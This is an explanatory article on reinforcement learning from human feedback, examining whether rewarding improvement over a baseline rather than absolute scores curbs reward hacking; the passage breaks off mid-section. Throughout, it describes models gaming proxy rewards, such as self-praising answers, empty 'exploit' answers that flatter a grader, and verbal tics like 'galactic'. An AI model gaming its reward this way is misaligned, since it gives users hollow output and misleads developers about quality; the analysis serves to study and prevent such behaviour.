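# Rewarding improvement over a baseline instead of absolute quality

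## What it means to reward improvement over a baseline

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. An absolute reward depends only on the output's own score, while a relative reward depends on how the output compares with another output, called the baseline. If a scoring model gives a new summary of an article 7 points and an older summary 5, the absolute reward for the new summary is 7, and the simplest relative reward is the difference, 2. The choice of reward matters because the scores are imperfect, and long training tends to magnify their flaws.

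### The training loop and its proxy reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the training loop for language models. Each step starts with a prompt x from a dataset. The policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a distribution π(y | x) over outputs y, produces one or more outputs. Each output gets a score, called the reward, and an update changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The output does not affect which prompt comes next, and the reward usually applies to the output as a whole.

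The score often comes from a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into one number. Developers fit it to choices that people or AI systems made between pairs of outputs. Other set-ups use a judge, a language model prompted to score one output or to choose between two. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for this kind of training, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 in the training loop.

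The policy starts from a model that can already write, and developers want to keep most of what it can do. They therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less it changes to raise the score.

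The number r is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly at the scale of training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise that quality, or that lower it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a case in which both quantities are visible. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on health questions. One judge graded each answer against a rubric, and a separate judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer praised itself. At some point in training, the rubric grade stalled or fell while the total reward kept climbing. Training without the bonus raised the model's score on the HealthBench test from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

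The researchers planted that flaw on purpose, but flaws also arise by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one in a released product. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them. An audit found this pattern in 76.2 percent of the datasets it covered. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. A few extra mentions of goblins do little harm, but they came from the same mechanism that produced the self-praise.

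### Scores without a common zero

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Each output i has a positive strength, written e^(r_i), and the chance that a judge prefers output i to output j is i's share of the two strengths:

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts one response's lead in score over another into the chance that it is preferred. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset.

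That formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and both outputs answer the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that one can therefore add any function C(x) of the prompt to the scores without changing the fit. For example, a reward model that gives two poems for the same request 1 and 3 points explains the data as well as one that gives them 101 and 103, if the two models agree on every other prompt. So an output that scores 6 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an output that scores 4 on another.

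A baseline for the same prompt removes the problem, because the unknown offset appears twice and cancels:

(r(x, y) + C(x)) − (r(x, baseline) + C(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, baseline)

This first argument for relative rewards is strongest when the reward is a curved or capped function of the score. For example, a cap at 5 points would constantly limit the reward on prompts with a high offset and never on prompts with a low one, even if the responses were equally good. With plain uncapped scores, the offset doesn't change which policy is best, as the next section proves.

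The argument depends on how developers collect the data. The offset for each prompt is free because they ask for choices between answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require this, and choices between answers to different prompts would constrain the offsets relative to each other.

The other finding is that an offset can carry information even when the training data don't determine it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each, pooled all the responses, and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores under each of six reward models. The kept responses had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for responses chosen at random. They then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve separately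 sampled responses to the same prompt and selected again. Mean helpfulness fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Raw scores evidently carry some information about which prompts received good answers, and subtraction removes it. This is a loss for someone filtering a dataset, but less clearly one for a policy in training, which cannot choose its prompts. The argument for subtraction is therefore only that raw scores are not guaranteed to be comparable across prompts.

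### What the baseline is, how the comparison works, and who controls it

Relative rewards take many forms, but most can be classified by what the baseline is, how the reward compares the two outputs, and whether the policy can change the baseline.

Some baselines are much harder to beat than others. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model before training begins and use their average score as the baseline. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call an output good if it beats a reference output, which they choose to suit the aim. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that", which any safe reply should match. For helpfulness, a refusal would be far too easy to beat, so they sample 64 outputs per prompt from the starting model and estimate the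 score at the 85th percentile.

The simplest comparison is subtraction, r(x, y) − b(x), where b(x) is the baseline's score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) passes the difference through the sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and makes it nearly flat once an output scores well above the baseline. Where quality is a physical measurement such as running time, the comparison can be a difference or ratio of measurements.

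A judge can also pick a winner instead of assigning scores. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies this to a model that proposes research ideas. The policy produces a group of ideas for one prompt, a judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The stated reason is that no objective standard exists for scoring a single idea and comparing two is easier, which is unrelated to offsets. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the same reason for role-playing tasks. Whether comparison makes a judge more reliable is an empirical question that this reasoning doesn't settle.

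The remaining question is about control. Shen and colleagues store their baseline scores before training, so nothing the policy does can alter them. That is a fixed baseline. A moving baseline changes during training, and its commonest form is the group baseline, made from several outputs that the policy samples for the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, works this way. In the notation of Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, it turns the rewards r_1 to r_G of a group into

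A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator estimates the advantage, the reward of an output minus the reward expected for that prompt. As the policy improves, the mean rises with it. The tournament of research ideas is an extreme case: every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is one half however good or bad the ideas become. A fixed baseline registers progress since the start of training, whereas a group baseline registers only which of the policy's present outputs are better than the others. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go a step further and describe games in which the opponent is itself a model in training, with a win rate of its own to maximise.

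### Opponents, answer keys and starting models

Papers use "reference" to mean an opponent, an answer key or the starting model, which causes some confusion. Only an opponent is a baseline in the sense of a relative reward.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, use a reference as an opponent. They train agents that search the web and write reports, and for each open-ended task Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reference report in advance. A judge reads that report alongside the policy's report and grades both on each item of a rubric. The weighted grades J, between 0 and 1, combine into

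J(policy's report) / (J(policy's report) + J(reference report))

If the two reports get equal grades, the policy's share is 0.5. If the policy's report gets 0.8 and the reference gets 0.6, the share is about 0.57. The training reward rises in steps with this share, so the policy can earn more by scoring above the reference.

An output scored against an answer key can match the key but never beat it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the usual reward for mathematics and code as 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The judge prompt in *Libra* (2025) likewise instructs the judge to treat the reference answer as authoritative. If the key is wrong, a correct answer receives a reward of 0. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

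A single training step can use both an answer key and a baseline. Suppose the policy gives eight answers to an algebra problem and two match the key. Those two get an absolute reward of 1, and the other six get 0. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, and then divides by the standard deviation. The baseline affects how strongly each answer moves the policy, but correctness still depends only on the key.

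The KL penalty compares the policy's probabilities with those of the starting model, which many papers call the reference model in this context. The penalty does not measure quality. An excellent output and a dreadful one contribute equally to it if the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's is the same for both. Shen and colleagues use the starting model both to write the baseline answers and to compute the penalty.

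### An example with three answers

We can compute the effect of each kind of relative reward in a small example. A user asks for advice on sleeping better, and the policy has three possible answers. The poor answer is thin but sincere. The honest answer gives sound advice. The exploit contains no advice and consists of long assurances that the answer is complete and expertly written, which the reward model scores very highly. The baseline is fixed at a score of 2.5, which could be the average score of a starting model that gives the poor and honest answers equally often and almost never gives the exploit.

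| Answer | Proxy score | True quality | Proxy score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Honest | 3.0 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Exploit | 7.0 | 0 | +4.5 |

Subtracting the baseline makes the poor answer's reward negative and the honest answer's positive, but the exploit still has the highest reward, four points above the honest answer, as before.

Advocates of relative rewards make two claims that this example can help to test. The first is that relative rewards encourage real gains. Shen and colleagues say that subtracting a baseline encourages the policy to improve on the baseline answers and makes training more robust to errors in the reward model. In their harmlessness comparison, judged by GPT-4 with people deciding the unclear cases, their policy beat a policy trained on raw scores 32.4 percent of the time, lost 14.7 percent of the time and tied the rest. For the claim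 to hold in the example, the relative reward must move the policy from the poor answer to the honest one more reliably than the raw score does.

The other claim is that relative rewards resist reward hacking. Fu and colleagues make this claim about the sigmoid of the difference between a response's reward and a baseline's. That reward is both relative and capped, so any benefit could come from either property. For the claim to hold here, the relative reward would have to keep the policy giving the honest answer even when it could use the exploit.

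## Subtracting a baseline leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose the reward is r(x, y) − b(x), where the baseline's score b(x) can depend on the prompt x but not on the output y. Subtracting b(x) lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount, the mean of b(x) over the prompts. A policy that leads another by 0.3 points on raw scores still leads by 0.3 points after the subtraction, so the best policy does not change.

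However, training follows noisy estimates of a gradient rather than ranking whole policies, and it usually includes a KL penalty. The result therefore needs checking for both the gradient estimates and the penalty.

### The expected gradient

For one prompt, the policy's average reward is the sum over outputs of π(y | x) · r(x, y). Its gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises this sum fastest. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π = π · ∇log π, so

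∇ Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own outputs, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling. It draws an output, computes the direction ∇log π(y | x) that makes this output more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. If the reward is negative, the parameters move in the opposite direction.

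Subtracting the baseline takes b(x) ∇log π(y | x) away from every estimate. The average of that term is

E[b(x) ∇log π(y | x)] = b(x) Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The output probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a reward that is the same for every output adds nothing to the policy gradient on average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof token by token, with a baseline that may also depend on the text written so far.

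The proof takes b(x) outside the sum, which works only if b(x) does not depend on y. The baseline can depend on almost anything else, including other outputs of the same policy, as long as the update treats it as a constant. The fixed baseline of 2.5 in the three-answer example meets this condition, so the gaps of 1 and 4 points between the answers have the same average effect on the policy as they would without it.

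### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the best policy has a known formula. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

Define a candidate policy π\* that multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to sum to 1:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Solving this for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

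β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Replacing r with r − b multiplies every exponential by exp(−b(x)/β), including those in Z(x), so the factor cancels and π\* does not change.

Suppose that the starting model gives the exploit once in a thousand answers and splits the rest equally between the poor and the honest answer. The best policies are then as follows, with or without the baseline:

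| Policy | Poor | Honest | Exploit | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 2.50 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 24.9% | 67.7% | 7.4% | 2.53 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 1.9% | 14.1% | 84.0% | 0.46 |

At β = 0.5, the raw scores give the honest answer a factor of e⁶ and the exploit a factor of e¹⁴. After subtraction, the factors are e¹ and e⁹. In both cases, the exploit's probability relative to the honest answer's grows by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Whether the exploit takes over therefore depends on the strength of the KL penalty and not on the baseline.

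Results from larger training runs are consistent with the algebra. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps. They subtracted the mean score of 16 outputs per prompt and did not divide the result by anything. The reward model's score rose steadily, but quality on a test of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, by which time about 60 percent of replies began with "Okay". In a separate run on creative writing, the test score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Subtracting the baseline did not prevent the decline, and the experiment cannot show whether it slowed the decline because every run used a baseline.

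Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, made the comparison with exact calculations on a toy problem. One action usually earns a reward for correctness, and another always earns a reward for brevity but is rarely correct. If the two rewards are added, the first action earns 1.01 on average and the second 1.10. The policy began with 45 percent of its probability on the correct action and 5 percent on the brief one. It first moved towards the correct action and then ended up at the brief one, whether it was trained with the exact gradient, group-mean subtraction or full GRPO.

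### Less noise in each update

Subtracting a baseline does change how much the individual gradient estimates vary. For example, a policy might give the poor answer and the honest answer equally often, with a single parameter that raises the probability of the honest one. For this parameter, ∇log π is +0.5 when the policy samples the honest answer and −0.5 when it samples the poor one.

With raw scores of 3 and 2, the two possible updates are +1.5 and −1.0. Their average, +0.25, points in the right direction, but half of the updates point the wrong way. A baseline of 2.5 turns the rewards into +0.5 and −0.5, and both possible updates become +0.25, which keeps the average the same and removes the noise. If the reward model added 100 points to every answer for this prompt, the raw updates would be +51.5 and −51, and training would need thousands of samples to detect the small difference in their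 sizes.

The baseline helps the policy move from the poor answer to the honest one with fewer samples, which gives some support to the claim that relative rewards encourage real gains. But the baseline would help the policy move to the exploit just as much.

How much a baseline helps in practice depends on how noisy the updates would be without it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that noise is a smaller problem for language models than for most reinforcement learning, because a trained starting model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. In its tests of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time, the setting with the most noise and the least bias reached the highest reward.

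### From REINFORCE to GRPO

Developers were using baselines for this purpose long before language models. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the sampling rule derived above. Its simplest baseline is the running average of all rewards so far, which is the same number for every prompt. Subtracting it removes an offset shared by all prompts but leaves the differences between easy and hard ones.

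PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the expected reward from each partial output, and uses that prediction as the baseline. This baseline adapts to the prompt, but the critic requires extra memory, and its errors affect the policy updates. Ahmadian and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate across their datasets and models.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) does not use a critic. Its baseline is the score of the caption that the current model writes by greedy decoding, taking the most probable word at each step. The model would give this caption in use, and a sampled caption earns a positive reward only if it scores higher, so in a sense the model is rewarded for self-improvement. The greedy caption does not depend on the sampled one, so the proof still applies and the expected gradient is the same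 as with the ordinary caption score. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) replaced the greedy caption with another baseline from earlier work and got better results without extra computation.

The leave-one-out method, RLOO, draws several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the mean reward of the others. Since the others are independent of the output in question, the proof covers this baseline as well. GRPO uses the mean of the whole group, which includes the output itself. This seems to break the rule, but the effect is only a constant factor:

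r_i − mean of all G rewards = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − mean of the other G − 1 rewards)

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for example, the first output gets an advantage of 0.75 if the baseline is the group mean and 1 if it is the leave-one-out mean. Liu and colleagues point out that the learning rate can absorb this factor, which is 4/3 here.

Although the group mean rises as the policy improves, the gradient still points towards higher raw scores, because the update doesn't differentiate through the mean.

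### The same optimum, but a different destination

The proofs describe averages, but each training run follows one random path. Early luck determines which outputs the policy samples later, and the policy can settle on a mediocre answer before it finds a better one. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline affects this risk even when it leaves the noise in the gradient estimates unchanged.

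The test problem has three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts out strongly favouring the two worse actions. The variance of the updates is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline give equal variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the minimum-variance baseline itself, got stuck on the action worth 0.7.

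The difference comes from the sign of the reward after the baseline is subtracted. When the baseline is low, nearly every sampled action gets a positive reward and becomes more likely to be sampled again, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline gives most sampled actions a negative reward, so the policy keeps trying other actions. In a simpler problem with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 percent of runs settled on the action worth 0, depending on the step size.

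These results use the natural policy gradient, a variant whose steps become very large for improbable actions. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient eventually escapes in the two-action problem, though this may take a very long time. Language models also start from a much better position than these toy policies. The experiments therefore show that a baseline can change the outcome of training, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

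*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that, for the natural gradient with a suitable step size, subtracting the policy's current expected reward guarantees that the policy converges to the action with the highest reward. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without a baseline.

This guarantee means that subtracting a baseline does not remove the incentive to reward hack. In the three-answer example, the exploit still has the highest reward. A policy with a poor baseline might settle on the honest answer and never discover the exploit, but a good baseline removes this accidental protection. Under the update rule of Chung and colleagues, a baseline of 5 would be even worse. Sampling the poor or the honest answer would always give a negative reward, and some of the probability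 that answer lost would go to the exploit before the policy had ever produced it.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The proof doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three outputs score 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02, their mean is 7.01 and their standard deviation is about 0.008, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 2, 5 and 8 give the same advantages. The division makes the gaps in the first group about 122 times as large and shrinks those in the second to about 0.41 times their original size.

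Amplifying a gap of 0.01 points speeds up learning if the gap reflects a real difference in quality, but if it comes from an error in the reward model, the policy is trained just as strongly on that error. Pref-GRPO, an image-generation method, replaces scores with win rates partly to address this problem.

The division also caps the advantage of an outlier. In a group of eight, a single output that scores higher than seven equal ones gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, however large its lead. An exploit that scores 7 among honest answers that score 3 gets the same advantage as an answer that scores 0.01 higher than the others.

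Within a group, dividing by a positive number leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. Across prompts it changes the weights, and that can change the objective. Suppose that answers are simply right or wrong and that the policy solves a prompt with probability p. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO follows approximately

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ (2 arcsin √p)

It therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. An increase in p from 1 to 2 percent counts about four times as much as an increase from 50 to 51 percent. A policy that always solves every prompt is best under both objectives, but the objectives can favour different policies when getting better at some prompts makes the policy worse at others.

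Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They also object to GRPO's division of each output's contribution by its length, which reduces the penalty on long wrong answers. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), keeps the subtraction and drops both divisions. They compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, the model's answers kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, its wrong answers were much shorter and its rewards were similar. This is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because the trial removed both divisions together and the division by length is the obvious cause of long wrong answers.

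*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a very small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the multiplier in training with groups of eight and found an average of 2.84 for its hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17 percent. The difference in usable groups was much larger, with the hardest prompts producing one 2.14 times per run on average and the easy ones 5.26 times. A group is unusable if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from it.

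Dropping the division doesn't give all prompts equal influence either. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the update. Under Dr. GRPO, a prompt that the policy solves half the time therefore has the most influence. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero.

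*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds that advantages are biased when an algorithm keeps only the mixed groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For example, a policy that solves a prompt 5 percent of the time fails all eight attempts in a group about 66 percent of the time. The average success rate in the remaining groups is about 15 percent, so the baseline is too high. With plain subtraction, however, the discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so discarding them changes the weight of the prompt's expected update but not its direction.

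### Scale and the KL penalty

Rescaling every reward by the same number is equivalent to changing the strength of the KL penalty, because the reward appears in the formula for the best policy only as r/β. For example, halving all rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty coefficient β.

This may explain a puzzling result from Fu and colleagues, who trained a small model with PPO on transformed rewards. One method subtracted the running mean of the rewards and divided by their running standard deviation. Another subtracted the running minimum and divided by the range between minimum and maximum. Although both methods subtract and then divide, after one epoch the policy trained with the first beat the starting model in 0.12 percent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, while the policy trained with the second beat it in 70.93 percent.

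The different subtractions cannot have caused this gap by changing which policy is best. However, the second method divides by the range of the scores, which is usually several times their standard deviation, so its rewards were smaller and its KL penalty was in effect stronger. Consistent with this, raising the penalty coefficient directly from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. The protection was temporary, and the second method's win rate declined during another epoch of training. Fu and colleagues themselves emphasise that the critic has more trouble learning to predict large rewards.

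### Do contrastive rewards work for the stated reason?

The contrastive rewards of Shen and colleagues are the most direct test of subtraction in training. Their baseline, the stored average score of the starting model's answers (five per prompt in the main results), is fixed for each prompt, so the invariance proof applies in full. Yet the gain over PPO on harmlessness was not an isolated result. On all four datasets their policy won more comparisons than it lost, by these margins:

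| Dataset | Lead over PPO, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 17.7 |
| Helpfulness | 23.0 |
| Summaries | 28.0 |
| PKU safety data | 6.1 |

The figures are less reliable than they look. The helpfulness entry has the same wins, ties and losses as the summary comparison with a different method, which suggests a copying error, and a later table gives the lead as 18.5 points. The percentages for summaries add up to 103. Each of the first three tests used about 100 prompts, so the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 13 points for harmlessness and 17 for helpfulness. Two independent reward models also give different estimates of the gain. On the safety data, one scores the new policy above PPO's in 51.8 percent of cases and the other in 76.3 percent. The results consistently favor the new policy, though, and some real improvement seems likely.

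Shen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain it. They assume that rewards are either 0 or 1 and that the reward model makes two kinds of error. With probability c₀ it gives a bad answer a 1, and with probability c₁ it gives a good answer a 0. They also assume that, once the true quality of the new answer is known, its reward is independent of the baseline answer's reward. They then state that the expected contrastive reward equals

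(1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the two rewards differ) · (2 · P(the new answer is good) − 1)

They read the first factor as a penalty on prompts where the reward model is unreliable, and the second as an incentive to differ from the baseline.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because the same reward model scores both answers to the same prompt and may misjudge both in the same way. More seriously, the formula fails in a simple case that meets the assumptions. If the reward model is perfect and the policy is still identical to the starting model, with 80 percent good answers, the expected difference between two independent answers is zero, but the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19.

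The raw reward already penalizes unreliable prompts before a baseline is subtracted. If a policy gives good answers with probability q, its expected raw reward is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)q, so increasing q adds less reward when the reward model's error rates, c₀ and c₁, are higher. Subtracting a stored baseline changes only the constant term.

Subtracting the baseline leaves the optimum unchanged, so something else must explain the gains, and scaling is one candidate. Shen and colleagues found that PPO's usual division by a running standard deviation hindered learning, so they removed it. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by λ, the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward. Early in training, the policy is barely better than its starting point, so the mean contrastive reward is close to zero and λ can be very large. For example, with a raw mean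 of 2.6 and a contrastive mean of 0.1, λ is 26, and multiplying by it changes the best policy because it weakens the KL penalty by the same factor relative to the reward.

The critic may also explain why subtracting a baseline helps training. With a perfect critic, PPO would already subtract the expected reward for each prompt, so adding an offset to all of a prompt's rewards would make no difference. A real critic has to learn each prompt's offset. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding such an offset changes PPO's updates for this reason, even though it doesn't change the preferences that the rewards represent. A stored baseline removes much of the offset in advance. The benefit should be greatest for reward models that learn from choices between answers, because their offsets are arbitrary. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that fitting a reward model to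 numerical ratings ties the offsets to the ratings.

Two observations fit the critic explanation, though neither is decisive. With one stored answer per prompt instead of five, the lead over PPO shrank to 2.9 points on helpfulness and 3.0 on summaries, as expected if a noisy baseline gives the critic a noisy offset to learn. Fu and colleagues found that their own relative reward, which is also bounded, helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. A cleaner test would keep the scaling fixed, switch only the subtraction on and off, and repeat the comparison with an algorithm that has no critic.

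For GRPO and leave-one-out training, algebra already gives the answer. If the same stored number b comes off every reward in a group, it also comes off the group's mean:

(r_i − b) − mean(r_j − b) = r_i − mean(r_j)

The standard deviation stays the same too. Without the rescaling by λ, contrastive rewards would leave every single GRPO update exactly as it was.

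## Limiting the reward for large gains

Subtracting a baseline leaves the best policy unchanged, but applying a curved function to the difference can change it. With a sigmoid, for example, the reward rises quickly as the score reaches the baseline and moves slightly above it, but barely increases once the score is far above it. Several methods limit the reward for large gains in this way because exploits often produce proxy scores unusually far above the baseline.

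### How a curve changes the incentive

In the three-answer example, the sigmoid turns the differences of −0.5, +0.5 and +4.5 into rewards of 0.378 for the poor answer, 0.622 for the honest one and 0.989 for the exploit. Moving from poor to honest now adds 0.245 to the reward, and moving from honest to the exploit adds 0.367. The second step is about 1.5 times as large as the first, down from 4 times with plain scores.

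The sigmoid always rises, so it keeps the three answers in the same order. But training compares the average rewards of policies, and applying the sigmoid to each score can reverse the order of those averages. Suppose one policy always gives the honest answer, while another gives the exploit a quarter of the time and the poor answer otherwise. On plain scores, the first policy averages 3 and the second 3.25, so training favours the second. With the sigmoid, the first averages 0.622 and the second 0.530, so training favours the first.

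A policy that always gives the exploit earns 0.989 and still beats both. The sigmoid therefore weakens the incentive to hack without removing it, so preventing hacking still depends on the KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it shrinks every difference at least fourfold, which has much the same effect as a stronger penalty. Comparing the two rewards at the same KL coefficient β would therefore be unfair, so we give each the β that maximizes mean true quality. If the starting model gives the exploit once in a thousand answers, as before, the highest mean true quality is 2.61 with plain scores, at a β of about 1.5, and 2.79 with the sigmoid, at a β of about 0.13.

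This is because the policy can learn more with the sigmoid before the exploit becomes as likely as the honest answer. As β falls, the two eventually become equally likely under either reward. At that point, the honest answer is 4.7 times as likely as the poor one with plain scores and 64 times as likely with the sigmoid.

One could go further and cap the score at 3 points, so that the exploit would earn no more than the honest answer. But an answer better than the honest one would then earn nothing extra either. Every flattened reward has this drawback to some degree.

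### The chance of beating a reference

Many curves flatten out, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues wanted a reason to prefer one of them. They begin with a goal: the trained policy should produce what the starting model would produce if one kept only its good outputs. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

π(y | x, good) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

The best policy under a KL penalty has a similar form, π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), where u is whatever reward the developers use. With β = 1, the two expressions match if

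u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y)

It remains to define "good". For Wang and colleagues it means beating the reference output, and the Bradley–Terry chance of that is the sigmoid of the difference in scores. The reward is therefore

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

This is the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation. Other values of β raise the probability to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, for instance, the policy favours outputs as if each had to beat the reference twice in a row.

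The curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 far below the reference, so improving a poor output raises the reward about as much as before. Above the reference, the curve flattens towards zero. Wang and colleagues give the example of two excellent outputs that beat the reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. With β = 1, training on plain scores raises the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.01 for LSC. A learned reward model can hardly distinguish two such outputs reliably, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

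In the three-answer example, LSC does better than the sigmoid:

| Reward | Poor | Honest | Exploit | Exploit step relative to honest step | Best mean true quality at any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −0.5 | +0.5 | +4.5 | 4.0 | 2.61 |
| Sigmoid | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.989 | 1.5 | 2.79 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.011 | 0.93 | 2.87 |

Wang and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and trained it against two reward models with 220 million parameters each, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They ran PPO at many strengths of the KL penalty so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. Policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates at every distance, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. At matched distances, they also produced fewer outputs with very low or very high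 scores. Two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, became less common.

A flatter reward also acts like a stronger KL penalty, so a comparison at one fixed β would mix the two effects. Because this experiment matches on KL, it is better evidence for the curve itself than most later experiments.

### Summed rewards as a logical "and"

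Developers often want several properties at once and add up the scores for each. A high score on one can then make up for a low score on another. Suppose one output has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. The plain scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.4 for both outputs, so training rewards them equally.

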